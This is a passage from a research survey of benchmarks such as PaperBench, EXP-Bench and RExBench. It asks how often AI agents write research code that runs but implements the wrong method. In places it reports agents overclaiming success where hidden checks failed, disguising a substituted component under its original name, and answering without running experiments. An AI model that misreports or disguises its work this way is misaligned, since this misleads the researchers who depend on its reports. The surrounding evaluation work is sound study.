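The three models look equally good if the grader checks only what the request asked for. Between 42% and 59% of the attempts that passed those checks broke an existing requirement. A longer checklist is always harder to pass in full, so the lower pass rate alone doesn't prove that the existing requirements are especially difficult. The 12-point gap that appears between DeepSeek and Kimi when those requirements are also checked is stronger evidence that the shorter checklist was incomplete.

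In one task, the agent had to repair the training of CylindFormer, a method for aligning images with 3D point clouds, according to its reference paper. Lin and colleagues compare two attempts that both restarted training, with a nonzero loss and changing weights. One passed all 20 items and the other passed 16. The lower-scoring attempt had mismatched coordinates, used one overlap test where the method needs separate tests in two and three dimensions, and changed both losses for matching points.

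Part of the change to the losses was replacing distance with squared distance without adjusting the thresholds. For example, a loss that ignores pairs of points less than 0.1 apart would ignore pairs up to about 0.32 apart if the same threshold were applied to squared distance. Lin and colleagues didn't measure how much the four deviations affected the final accuracy.

In another attempt at this repair, DeepSeek kept the name of the KPConv component, which should combine information from neighbouring points, but replaced its contents with layers that process each point separately. A reviewer who relied on names in the diff could easily approve this. A unit test could expose the substitution by moving one point's neighbours and checking whether the component's output for that point changes.

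The checklist scores also depend on how strict the judge is. Lin and colleagues had two other models, DeepSeek and Qwen, grade part of the work, and the two agreed on 92.8% of 9,874 verdicts. In 648 of the 715 disagreements, DeepSeek failed an item that Qwen passed. Because one failed item fails a task, such a difference can change the main score considerably, even though the judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order. Lin and colleagues haven't yet compared the judges with independent human marks, so it isn't clear which is closer to an expert's standard.

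## How much agent-written research code runs but implements the wrong method?

In RExBench, about half of the programs that Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 got to run gave the wrong result. Each agent had 21 of these wrong programs, which is only 35% of its 60 attempts because that total includes attempts that crashed.

### Two ways to count

Let $R$ mean that a submission runs and $F$ that it is faithful. The share of all submissions that run but are wrong is $P(R \text{ and not } F)$. The share of running submissions that are wrong is

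$$P(\text{not } F \mid R) = \frac{P(R \text{ and not } F)}{P(R)}.$$

Suppose an agent makes 100 submissions, 60 of them run, and 24 of those 60 are faithful. The other 36 run but implement the wrong method. They make up 36% of all submissions and 60% of those that run.

The second figure is the one a researcher needs after receiving a program that runs, because it gives the chance that the program is wrong. The first is more useful for estimating how many hidden mistakes an agent will produce over many tasks. Crashes are obvious, but someone has to look for the other 36.

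The two shares can move in opposite directions. If only 20 of an older agent's 100 submissions ran and 4 of those were faithful, the other 16 would make up 16% of all submissions and 80% of those that ran. The newer agent's running code is more likely to be faithful, but the newer agent produces more than twice as many programs that run and implement the wrong method.

To calculate either share, evaluators have to check both whether each submission runs and whether it is faithful. If they report only that 60% of submissions ran and 30% were faithful, the share that ran but implemented the wrong method could range from 30%, if every faithful submission ran, to 60%, if every faithful submission crashed.

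### PaperBench's scores by type of requirement

Starace and colleagues break PaperBench's 2025 scores down into code, execution and result requirements.

| Agent or group | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| o1, IterativeAgent, 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| o1, BasicAgent | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
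| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

PaperBench concludes that the models are good at writing a lot of code but not at integrating it, testing it and getting it to run. Comparing its two scaffolds supports this conclusion, since IterativeAgent more than doubled o1's code score but left its execution score about the same. Even the best human attempts met only a fifth of the execution requirements, though this was measured on three papers rather than all 20.

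The 38.8-point difference between 43.3 and 4.5 mostly reflects code that the judge considered correct but that the submission never ran successfully. This is the opposite of code that runs but implements the wrong method, so the difference does not measure how common such code is.

A script that trains one small model and finishes without an error can still fail most of the execution requirements, so the execution score also isn't the share of programs that run. A submission without a reproduce.sh script gets zero for execution and results, even if its code would have worked.

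Even if the execution score measured whether code runs, separate averages for code and execution would not show whether the code that ran was correct. Suppose two agents each attempt papers A and B, and both average 50% on code and 50% on execution. The first writes correct code for A, runs it, and submits nothing for B. The second writes correct code for A that crashes and incorrect code for B that runs. Only the second agent has produced code that runs but is wrong.

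The marks for individual requirements contain more information than the averages. An evaluator could pair each execution requirement with the code requirements for the same step, then count the steps that ran with incorrect code. PaperBench's rubrics don't specify these pairs, so someone would have to add them.

### Joint grading in EXP-Bench

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same submissions ran and whether they were correct. The benchmark has 461 tasks from 51 papers published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2024. The agent gets a research question, a general description of the method, and the paper's repository with the relevant scripts removed, but it may not open the paper. It has 40 minutes to design an experiment, write the code, run it and answer the question.

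Each task has a reference solution based on the paper and its code. There are four scores:

- Design is the share of the expected variables, constants and procedures that the agent's plan gets right.
- Implementation is the share of the required code components that the agent supplies.
- Execution records whether the code runs in a clean container and produces the expected outputs.
- Conclusion measures how well the agent's answer agrees with the reference answer.

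A language model, o3-mini, first checks the agent's logs for forbidden shortcuts, such as opening the paper or using made-up data, and then grades everything except execution. Kon and colleagues ran the code for only some of the tasks, because running it takes so long, and they left out submissions that failed the shortcut check.

They also report how often an implementation both suited the task and ran. The counts and shares below are calculated from their percentages.

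| Scaffold and model | Checked | Ran | Ran and correct | Wrong, of all checked | Wrong, of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 235 | 78 | 35 | 18% | 55% |
| OpenHands, o3-mini | 420 | 63 | 12 | 12% | 81% |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 237 | 22 | 3 | 8% | 86% |
| IterativeAgent, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 111 | 28 | 6 | 20% | 79% |
| OpenHands, Amazon Nova Pro | 56 | 15 | 0 | 27% | 100% |
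| IterativeAgent, Amazon Nova Pro | 215 | 39 | 0 | 18% | 100% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-R1 | 140 | 1 | 0 | 1% | 100% |
| All | 1,414 | 246 | 56 | 13% | 77% |

Only one of DeepSeek-R1's 140 programs ran, and that one was wrong. Programs that ran but were wrong therefore make up less than 1% of all its programs, but 100% of those that ran. The first share is the lowest in the table only because almost none of its programs ran.

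The 77% probably overstates how often running code used the wrong method, because the grader also checks for missing parts. The most common implementation problem, at 39.7%, was a missing essential component. The agent sometimes left out techniques such as Mixup, which trains a model on blends of pairs of examples. A program without Mixup still trains normally, so it clearly counts as running code that implements the wrong method. But a program that implements the method and never calculates one of the required metrics is better described as unfinished.

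The grader, o3-mini, had an F1 of only 0.72 on PaperBench's code requirements, so some of the 190 programs it marked wrong may be correct. The count could also be too low, because Kon and colleagues excluded programs that used made-up data, and such programs usually run. They also ran code from different numbers of tasks for each agent, so small differences between the rows mean little. All of these models are old by 2026 standards.

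Success falls much further when every part has to be right. Among the tasks selected for execution, the average score was 20.6% when only the check for shortcuts applied. It fell to 3.7% when the design and conclusion also had to be correct, to 0.4% when the implementation did too, and to 0.2% when the code also had to run. Only 3 of the 1,414 submissions passed every check, two by o3-mini and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

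Part of that fall is arithmetic. If an agent got each of four parts right on 70% of tasks, with each part independent of the others, it would get all four right on only 24%. Fifty-six submissions had a correct implementation that ran, but most of these failed on the design or the conclusion, so the 0.2% doesn't measure how often the code was faithful. Kon and colleagues noticed that agents using OpenHands often gave plausible answers without running the experiment, which earned them partial credit.

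### Failures caused by the environment

A faithful implementation can also fail because of problems with its setup. In EXP-Bench, 29.4% of execution problems came from missing or misconfigured software, and another 23.8% came from errors in scripts and files, such as missing trained weights.

*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this step separately. Agents were given 44 research repositories created since January 2024 and asked to install everything needed to run the code. They started with a nearly empty container and two GPUs. They could add setup scripts but could not change the existing code, so failures don't measure an agent's ability to implement a method.

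Wang and colleagues then ran hidden checks on each finished environment. They tested four agents: Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code with GLM-4.7, and NexAU with a DeepSeek-based model. Each check ran only on the repositories it applied to.

| Check | Success rate, lowest to highest agent |
|---|---|
| The installed software can access a GPU | 79.5–93.2% |
| The repository's program runs on the processor alone | 51.7–58.6% |
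| The program runs on one GPU | 41.9–48.8% |
| The program runs on several GPUs | 34.4–37.5% |

The result therefore depends heavily on the definition of "runs". Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 set up GPU access for 41 of 44 repositories, but the program ran on a GPU for only 18 of 43. These checks used the smallest practical configuration, so some of the 18 could still fail in a full experiment.

The repository for Sapiens, from Facebook's research group, needs a package called mmcv, which can appear to be installed even when some of its compiled parts are missing. Two agents installed more than 11 gigabytes of software and got access to the GPU, but training stopped as soon as it needed one of the missing parts.

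The agents' own reports were also unreliable. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 claimed 20 times that something worked when the hidden check failed, compared with 4 times for Codex. Codex more often left an answer blank when it was uncertain, which reduced its false claims but did not make more programs run.

Environment failures can hide code that would run but implement the wrong method. In the invented example, 40 of the 100 submissions crashed. Suppose missing packages caused all 40 crashes, and 16 of the crashed submissions are faithful, the same proportion as among those that ran. With the packages installed, all 100 run and 60 are wrong. The share of all submissions that run but are wrong rises from 36% to 60% with no change to the method code, while the share of running submissions that are wrong stays at 60%.

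That second share stays the same only if environment failures are equally common for faithful and unfaithful code. Complicated methods may be harder both to install and to implement. If so, the programs that run come disproportionately from the easier papers, and the share of them that are wrong understates how often agents implement the wrong method.

### Evidence from 2026

*RECLAIM* allows a rough estimate for agents that build a method from a paper. Its four agents made 132 attempts at papers without released code, and a language model labelled the attempts by main outcome. About 28 reproduced the result or ran a faithful pipeline but got a different result. In 35, the agent ran the wrong experiment or measured the wrong thing. In another 38, the agent wrote the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Most of the remaining attempts produced no result or had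 no label.

Of the roughly 100 attempts that produced a result, between about 35% and a little over 70% were wrong, depending on how many of those 38 unchecked implementations were faithful. None of the 38 reproduced its target, so at least some probably contain mistakes, but faithful pipelines often miss their targets too. The agents didn't include any Claude, GPT or Gemini model, because of the cost.

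Researchers in neighbouring fields have measured the gap more cleanly. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tests agents on European Union statistics and reports "silent error among executable" outputs, which equals $P(\text{not } F \mid R)$ if a wrong statistic counts as unfaithful. The share of exactly correct answers in 90 runs rose from 27.8% with the task alone to 51.1% with metadata added, and reached 76.7% in both conditions that allowed three attempts.

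*CausalVerify* (2026) uses a similar design for statistical estimates of cause and effect. Models write code to analyse simulated data, and the benchmark records whether the code runs and whether its estimate falls within a fixed range around the reference estimate. Code must run to count as correct, so the share that runs but gives a wrong estimate is the share that runs minus the share that is correct. Correctness is easier to check here than for a machine learning paper, because the reference estimate comes from the same data and a faithful analysis should give a similar result.

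Counts of mistakes are harder to convert into either share. *PaperCompiler* compares code that PaperCoder and PaperCompiler generated for 90 papers with the authors' repositories. Each system's code received about 2,600 comments, and 28.0% of those for PaperCoder and 24.6% for PaperCompiler concerned a degraded algorithm. One bad program can receive many comments, so these percentages aren't shares of programs, and they don't show which programs ran.

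Other studies are more useful for the kinds of mistake they describe. The grading instructions in *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) tell judges to verify an algorithm from its code instead of its label, and list three common failures:

- MC-dropout estimates a model's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. The faulty code disables that randomness during evaluation, so every run gives the same answer and the model appears completely certain.
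- CMA-ES searches for good solutions by sampling candidates and learning which directions are promising. The faulty code never updates the covariance matrix that stores what it has learned about those directions.
- NOTEARS looks for a network of causes in which no variable can cause itself through a loop. The faulty code uses Lasso, an ordinary regression method that doesn't rule out loops.

All three could run normally and produce the expected kind of output. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* reports a similar substitution by an agent that had to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate factor. The agent subtracted one treatment coefficient from another and left out the adjusted regression and the weighted calculation in the original code.

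A paper's score can be accurate even when its code implements a different method. *ScientistOne* (2026) examines 75 papers written by AI agents. The program submitted with one of them worked but used a different algorithm from the one in the paper. For example, it called the full simulator at every step instead of using a surrogate, an approximation that takes less compute.

Outsiders often can't determine from what research teams publish how much agent-written code runs but implements the wrong method. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, found that 83% of the systems release code but only 38% release random seeds and records of their runs. Without those records, a reader can inspect the method in the released code but can't tell whether that code produced the reported number.

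### Comparing the benchmarks

Benchmarks that check both whether code runs and whether it implements the right method suggest that at least half of the running research code written by agents from 2024 and 2025 was wrong. The share was about 55% for the best agent in EXP-Bench, slightly over half for the two leading agents in RExBench's original study, and about 69% for functions in SciReplicate-Bench written with the full scaffold. These figures are similar, but the benchmarks define correctness differently, and some of the code they count as wrong reflects reasonable choices or unfinished work. The figures don't establish a rate for the strongest agents of late 2026, and none comes from rebuilding a whole paper from scratch.

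The table compares the main benchmarks' evidence on the gap between code that runs and code that implements the right method. It includes SciCoQA for comparison because its real cases come from code written by people.

| Benchmark | Task | What it reveals about the gap | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciReplicate-Bench | Write one function in an existing repository | Both shares, if failing a test counts as unfaithful | How many failures were reasonable choices |
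| LMR-Bench | Restore missing functions | How many functions pass the tests and how many satisfy experts | How many of the failures ran |
| ResearchCodeBench | Implement part of a recent paper | The share of errors in code that ran | The rate for whole papers |
| PaperBench | Rebuild a paper from scratch | Average scores for code, execution and results | Both shares |
| PaperBench Code-Dev | Write a paper's code without running it | How much of the required code a judge considers correct | Whether any of it runs |
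| ReproduceBench | Rebuild a paper's main experiments | How much code runs and how far its results are from the reference | How many running programs are unfaithful |
| RExBench | Extend an existing codebase | Both shares, if a matching result counts as faithful | Whether the code behind a matching result is correct |
| ARE-bench | Continue a researcher's project | How often the code meets every requirement | How many of the failures ran |
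| EXP-Bench | Design and run an experiment in a partial repository | Both shares, for the submissions that the researchers ran | How many failures were wrong and how many unfinished |
| ResearchEnvBench | Install the software for existing code | How often the environment stops code from running | Whether agents can implement a method |
| CORE-Bench | Rerun the authors' code | Whether agents can get existing code to produce its results | Whether agents can implement a method |
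| *RECLAIM* | Reproduce one result from each paper | A wide range for the wrong share | Whether the unchecked implementations were faithful |
| SciCoQA | Find conflicts between papers and code | Which known conflicts models can detect | How often agents' own code contains conflicts |

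## How have faithfulness scores changed with newer models and scaffolds?

PaperBench offers the best available view of change over time because researchers and AI developers have kept publishing scores on it since the original study. On PaperBench Code-Dev, a variant that grades code without running it, o1 scored 43.4% in April 2025. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team reported 93.0% for its own model, Qwen3.8-Max. The two evaluations used different models, scaffolds and judges, so the roughly 50-point difference is not entirely due to better implementation of papers.

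### Tracing recent scores to their sources

Websites that collect benchmark results often leave out the details needed to interpret them. LLM Stats lists a score of 63.5% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 beside a description of the full PaperBench, but the score is for Code-Dev, according to an appendix to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026). A reader who compared it with o1's full PaperBench score of 24.4% would see a rise of 39 points, when the rise over o1's Code-Dev score is 20 points.

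Moonshot averaged the score over five runs. Its report also gives 72.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 63.7% for GPT-5.2 and 47.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Moonshot marks the Claude and GPT scores as its own measurements but not the DeepSeek score, which presumably comes from elsewhere and may reflect different settings.

The 93.0% score has a similar history. Alibaba (2026) launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026, and Qwen's model page lists the score in a row labelled only "PaperBench". According to a note under the table, the score is for Code-Dev with the BasicAgent scaffold, judged by Claude Opus 4.6 and averaged over three runs of up to 12 hours. The page therefore confirms the number and the variant, but the score is still a company's measurement of its own product.

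OpenAI has published results closer to the full benchmark. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) covers ten of the 20 papers, each of which needs less than 10 gigabytes of external data. OpenAI scored single attempts without web browsing, and it describes the task as including running experiments. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored higher than any previous OpenAI model. GPT-5.2 scored one percentage point lower on a ten-paper subset that OpenAI describes in the same words.

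Other scores come from scaffold developers. Hu and colleagues report 73.7% for ReproAgent and compare it with several earlier systems, including DeepCode, which treats replication as a general coding task for agents, and AiScientist, from *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen and colleagues, 2026). *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) measures the effect of giving agents a library of techniques and working code from related papers.

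### PaperBench scores since April 2025

The first table covers the full benchmark.

| Date | Model | Scaffold | Judge | Papers | Run by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BasicAgent | o3-mini | 20 | Starace and colleagues | 21.0% |
| April 2025 | o1 | IterativeAgent | o3-mini | 20 | Starace and colleagues | 24.4% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Not stated | Not stated | 10 | OpenAI | New high among OpenAI's models |
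| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Not stated | Not stated | 10 | OpenAI | One point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |

The second table covers Code-Dev. "Not stated" means that the report or comparison supplying the score doesn't give the detail.

| Date | Model | Scaffold | Judge | Papers | Run by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o1 | IterativeAgent | o3-mini | 20 | Starace and colleagues | 43.4% |
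| 2025 | o3-mini | PaperCoder | o3-mini | 5 | *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* | 42.3% |
| 2025 | o3-mini | PaperCoder with code library | o3-mini | 5 | *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* | 53.2% |
| December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepCode | Not stated | 20 | DeepCode's developers | 73.5% |
| February 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Moonshot AI | 63.5% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Moonshot AI | 63.7% |
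| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Moonshot AI | 72.9% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | AiScientist | Not stated | 20 | AiScientist's developers | 30.5% |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | ReproAgent | Code-Dev protocol | 20 | Hu and colleagues | 39.7% |
| August 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ReproAgent | Code-Dev protocol | 20 | Hu and colleagues | 73.7% |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | Qwen | 64.8% |
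| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | Qwen | 80.3% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | Qwen | 88.8% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | Qwen | 90.5% |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | BasicAgent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not stated | Qwen | 93.0% |

The scores rise over time, but they don't form a single series. For example, Moonshot's and Qwen's results have no model in common, so readers can't compare a shared model's scores to check whether one company's evaluation was easier.

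Scores for the same model and scaffold differ widely between two of the 2025 studies. With BasicAgent, o3-mini met 5.1% of the code requirements in the original study and scored 17.9% in *What Makes AI Research Replicable?*. The second study used five papers instead of 20, limited each run to one hour, and kept the best of three attempts. Keeping the best of three would by itself raise the average score by about four points if repeated attempts at a paper had a standard deviation of five points.

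Hu and colleagues' main comparison mixes the two variants of the benchmark. They list an average of 19.8% for BasicAgent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and put ReproAgent 53.9 points higher. But that 19.8% averages the paper-by-paper scores that Starace and colleagues reported for the full benchmark. Hu and colleagues list a more suitable baseline of 35.4% in an appendix, which reduces the gain to 38.3 points.

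The 35.4% seems to be Claude's average on the code requirements during full runs, not its score from a separate Code-Dev run. This probably matters little, since the two measures differed by only 0.1 points for o1. The larger problem is that the 38.3-point difference combines the effects of a new scaffold and a much newer model.

### How much comes from the model?

Some comparisons change only the model or only the scaffold.

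| Kept the same | Changed | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | BasicAgent to IterativeAgent | 19.5% to 43.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BasicAgent to IterativeAgent | 35.4% to 27.5% |
| o3-mini, five papers | BasicAgent to PaperCoder | 17.9% to 42.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | BasicAgent to IterativeAgent | 19.3% to 20.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | BasicAgent to ReproAgent | 19.3% to 39.7% |
| ReproAgent | Gemini 3 Flash to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.7% to 73.7% |
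| BasicAgent, judged by Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.7-Max to Qwen3.8-Max | 64.8% to 93.0% |

(The first two rows use averages on the code requirements from full runs.)

In 2025, changing the scaffold could more than double a model's score, partly because the IterativeAgent scaffold kept o1 from stopping early. IterativeAgent helped Gemini 3 Flash much less, raising its score by 1.3 points while the mean cost rose from $6.25 to $27.44.

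In the later comparisons, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of scaffold. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Claude Sonnet 4.5 inside ReproAgent added 34 points, whereas replacing BasicAgent with ReproAgent while keeping Gemini added about 20. The two models differ in developer, size and price, so the 34-point gain doesn't measure progress between generations. Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max are successive models from one developer, and switching to the newer one added 28 points.

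The highest scores in the Code-Dev table all come from BasicAgent, a very simple scaffold. Recent models evidently need less scaffolding than o1 did to write most of the code a rubric requires. These reports don't include a run of Qwen3.8-Max, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 in DeepCode or ReproAgent, so they don't show whether elaborate scaffolds are still useful.

### ReproAgent's two channels

ReproAgent uses two "channels", Hu and colleagues' term for the paper's stated requirements and the evidence from related repositories. It keeps both available through planning, writing and repair so that the agent doesn't lose a requirement between reading the paper and writing the relevant file.

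In the requirements channel, ReproAgent assigns every requirement to a group of related tasks and then to at least one file. When it writes the file, it records which lines implement the requirement. A reviewing step then marks the requirement as passing, missing, in the wrong place, or in conflict with the source. If any of these steps fails, the system creates a repair request that names the faulty files and lists the requirements that already pass, so the repair doesn't undo them. It allows up to five rounds of repair for the whole repository.

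The evidence channel holds borrowed code and information about how similar projects are structured, such as where they put their training scripts and settings. ReproAgent attaches each piece of evidence to the tasks it supports, so the agent doesn't see unrelated code while writing a file.

To measure what each channel contributes, Hu and colleagues removed one at a time and ran all 20 papers again with Gemini 3 Flash.

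| Version of ReproAgent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels | 39.7% | 41.8% |
| Without the requirements channel | 25.6% | 24.6% |
| Without the evidence channel | 21.6% | 21.4% |

The full version of ReproAgent beat both reduced versions on every paper. Each version was run only once per paper, so the differences on individual papers are unreliable. But if removing a channel had no effect, the chance of the full version winning on all 20 papers would be about one in a million. Without the evidence channel, ReproAgent scored barely higher than IterativeAgent's 20.6%, even with its planning and repair.

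The effects of removing the requirements or the evidence differ greatly between papers. *Sample-specific Masks* adapts an image model by adding a learned pattern through a mask that it generates for each image. ReproAgent scored 53.8% on this paper with both channels and 21.3% without the requirements. Without them, it still wrote a runnable framework but left out baselines and ablations that the paper names. On *Bridging Data Gaps*, the evidence mattered more. Removing it lowered the score from 50.6% to 13.9% because the agent wrote less of the data handling, experiment wiring and file output.

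The evidence channel may help more with this kind of structure than with the science. Hu and colleagues print one item that the system attached to the forgetting penalty described earlier (default $\lambda$ of 10,000). The quoted lines begin a function that sets up a network layer's weights, and they contain nothing about the penalty. The system matched them on terms such as "in_features" and "out_features", which are common in neural network code, and gave the match a confidence of 1.0. A programmer might use the lines as a template, but they don't show how to calculate the penalty.

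With Gemini 3 Flash, ReproAgent led AiScientist by 9.2 points on average and scored higher on 15 of the 20 papers. Based on the variation between papers, the lead has a standard error of about three points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Hu and colleagues took AiScientist's scores from its developers' report, so a difference in judging could account for some of the lead. They label those scores as Code-Dev results, and that label also needs checking against the original report, given the mix-up with the Claude baselines.

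With Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReproAgent and DeepCode are effectively tied, although Hu and colleagues write that ReproAgent "edges past" DeepCode. ReproAgent's average score was 0.2 points higher, but the standard error of that difference is about 2.5 points. Each system scored higher on ten papers, and their scores on a typical paper differed by about ten points. DeepCode's score averages three runs per paper, while ReproAgent's is from a single run.

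Hu and colleagues argue that ReproAgent's lead comes from its two channels rather than from any particular model. Their Gemini results support this for one fairly weak model. The tie with DeepCode doesn't show that the same holds for Claude, and they didn't repeat the ablations with Claude, so it is unknown how much the channels contribute to the 73.7% score.

### Adding a library of working code

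*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* holds the judge, papers and models fixed and changes only the information available to the agent. It introduces executable knowledge graphs, which link each technique from a set of papers to code that implements it and a test script. A language model extracts the techniques, finds matching code in the papers' repositories, and debugs it until it runs. The system drops techniques that have no matching code. The final graph covers 42 papers related to the five being replicated and excludes the repositories on PaperBench's blacklist.

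| Scaffold and model | Without the graph | With the graph | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BasicAgent, o3-mini | 17.9% | 24.6% | 6.7 |
| IterativeAgent, o3-mini | 24.6% | 31.9% | 7.3 |
| IterativeAgent, DeepSeek-R1 | 27.0% | 35.2% | 8.2 |
| PaperCoder, o3-mini | 42.3% | 53.2% | 10.9 |
| PaperCoder, DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 60.3% | 8.1 |

Much of the seemingly consistent gain came from one paper, a study of how direct preference optimisation makes a language model less toxic. BasicAgent with o3-mini gained 24.3 points on that paper and an average of 2.3 on the other four. IterativeAgent with DeepSeek-R1 gained 31.2 points on it and 2.4 on the rest. PaperCoder's gains with o3-mini were more even, averaging 7.8 points without that paper.

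Code was the most useful part of the graph. For PaperCoder with o3-mini, removing the code lowered the score by 4.6 points, compared with 2.1 for removing the paper overview and 1.1 for removing the written descriptions of techniques. Raw snippets improved the results, but snippets that a language model had tidied up without checking their relevance did not. According to the study, well-formatted code for a similar but different technique can mislead an agent. An agent that copies such code could easily produce a program that runs but implements the wrong method.

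### Why the rise may overstate the improvement

The judge changed from o3-mini to Claude Opus 4.6 between the first and last rows of the Code-Dev table. Either a more lenient judge or a more accurate one would raise the scores. The hypothetical judge described earlier, which is right 80% of the time, would give 74% to a repository that satisfies 90% of its requirements. A judge that is right 95% of the time would give the same code 86%. The 80%-accurate judge couldn't give more than 80% even to a perfect repository, so scores in the nineties require a judge that rarely marks correct code as wrong.

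Training data may also inflate the scores of later models, as Starace and colleagues warned. The data for a model trained in 2025 or 2026 could include the papers, their original repositories and other people's reimplementations. The rubrics are also available to anyone who runs the benchmark. On Code-Dev, an agent that accurately recalled the original code could earn most of the marks without reading the paper closely.

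Measures against copying also vary between evaluations. For another benchmark, in which agents build whole repositories, Qwen blocked commands that could download the original project. Its note on PaperBench doesn't mention a similar step or a search for blacklisted addresses like the one in the original PaperBench study.

Qwen3.8-Max comes first on only one of the 12 coding tests in Qwen's table, PaperBench. Claude Fable 5 beats it by 12 points on SWE-bench Pro, which tests software repairs, and by nine on MLS-Bench-Lite. Qwen3.8-Max may be unusually good at replicating papers, but this pattern would also appear if its training covered PaperBench's papers or similar rubrics especially well.

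One way to test for memorisation is to alter a detail in the paper. The FRE method sorts rewards into 32 bins, so a researcher could change 32 to 24 throughout the paper and the rubric. An agent that relies on memory might then write 32 instead of 24. None of the reports in the tables describes such a test.

Scaffold builders can also fit their systems to the benchmark without any training. Hu and colleagues designed ReproAgent around requirements much like a rubric's and took some of its related repositories from PaperBench's metadata. The 42 papers in the knowledge graph study were selected specifically for the five papers it tested. Neither approach breaks the rules, and someone replicating a new paper could build the same kinds of resources. But these systems could score higher on PaperBench than on papers their developers hadn't seen while designing them.

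Finally, Code-Dev rewards code that looks complete. For *Sample-specific Masks*, Hu and colleagues show part of the generated program that sets up four baselines, PAD, NARROW, MEDIUM and FULL, with the same settings under different names. Another file could still make them behave differently, but the judge would have to find it and follow the names through the program. Running the baselines and comparing their masks would show immediately whether they differ.

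The original study gives a rough idea of how much scores can fall when the code has to run. Its fitted line converts a Code-Dev score of 93.0% to a full score of about 47%. That line describes o1 in 2025, and newer agents are probably better at running experiments, so it isn't a prediction for Qwen3.8-Max. Still, the gap shows that a Code-Dev score of 93.0% doesn't mean agents can now replicate nearly all of a paper.

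### Why much of the gain is probably real

Leniency alone could explain the rise only if the judge could barely tell satisfied requirements from unsatisfied ones. Suppose Qwen3.8-Max satisfied only half of the requirements, and the judge passed 98% of those. To report 93%, it would also have to pass 88% of the requirements that the code didn't satisfy. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, may pass plausible code too easily, but it gave Qwen3.7-Max 64.8% in the same row, so it doesn't pass nearly everything. It also ranked a Qwen model and a GPT model above two models from its own developer, which counts against bias towards that developer as an explanation.

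The gains from scaffolds and knowledge graphs are also hard to attribute to training data. Gemini 3 Flash had the same training data with and without ReproAgent's channels. A scaffold might help a model recall papers from its training data, but the simplest explanation for the higher scores is that the model had better information and kept track of it.

Scores have also risen on tasks that require working code. On RExBench's 12 extensions, the share of attempts that matched the reference solution rose from 27% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42% with Claude 4.5 Opus. Both models used the same scaffold and were scored the same way, without a language model as judge. The extensions require new experiments, so better recall of the original papers wouldn't be enough to complete them.

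Recent agents therefore almost certainly write much more of a paper's method correctly than o1 did in 2025, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The comparison between 43.4% and 93.0% is too mixed to measure it. OpenAI's ten-paper test is also a reason for caution, because GPT-5.2 did no better on it than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a month earlier.

### Comparisons across generations

None of the reports in the tables holds the judge, scaffold and papers fixed from o1 to the models of late 2026. Qwen's row comes closest for Code-Dev. Its note implies that all five models had the same judge and scaffold, and the row includes two successive Qwen models, but no model from the original study. OpenAI's cards describe the ten papers in the same way, but the company ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at "Extra High" reasoning effort and GPT-5.2 at "high". GPT-5.2's lower setting could have hidden a small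 improvement.

Rerunning o1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet alongside a current model and grading both with the same judge would remove much of the uncertainty. If the old submissions still exist, that judge could regrade them instead. Any increase in their scores would show how much of the rise came from the change of judge.

These reports also don't track the gap between code that runs and code that implements the method. Code-Dev can't measure this gap because it doesn't run the submissions, and the full benchmark's average scores don't show it either.

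RExBench reports results for three Claude models using the OpenHands scaffold. Among programs that ran, about 41% gave the wrong result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 51% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 48% for Claude 4.5 Opus, excluding the task with inconsistent figures. Success rates rose over the three models, but the programs that ran didn't become clearly more likely to be correct. Each model had only 27 to 42 programs that ran, so the differences could be due to chance, and the results end in late 2025.

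## What does expert grading cost, and how far does that limit verification?

Marking a PaperBench submission by hand takes an expert tens of hours, and experts must first write a rubric for the paper. They write the rubric once per paper but have to mark every submission, so writing time limits how many papers an evaluation can include, and marking time limits how many submissions it can check by hand.

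### Building the standard

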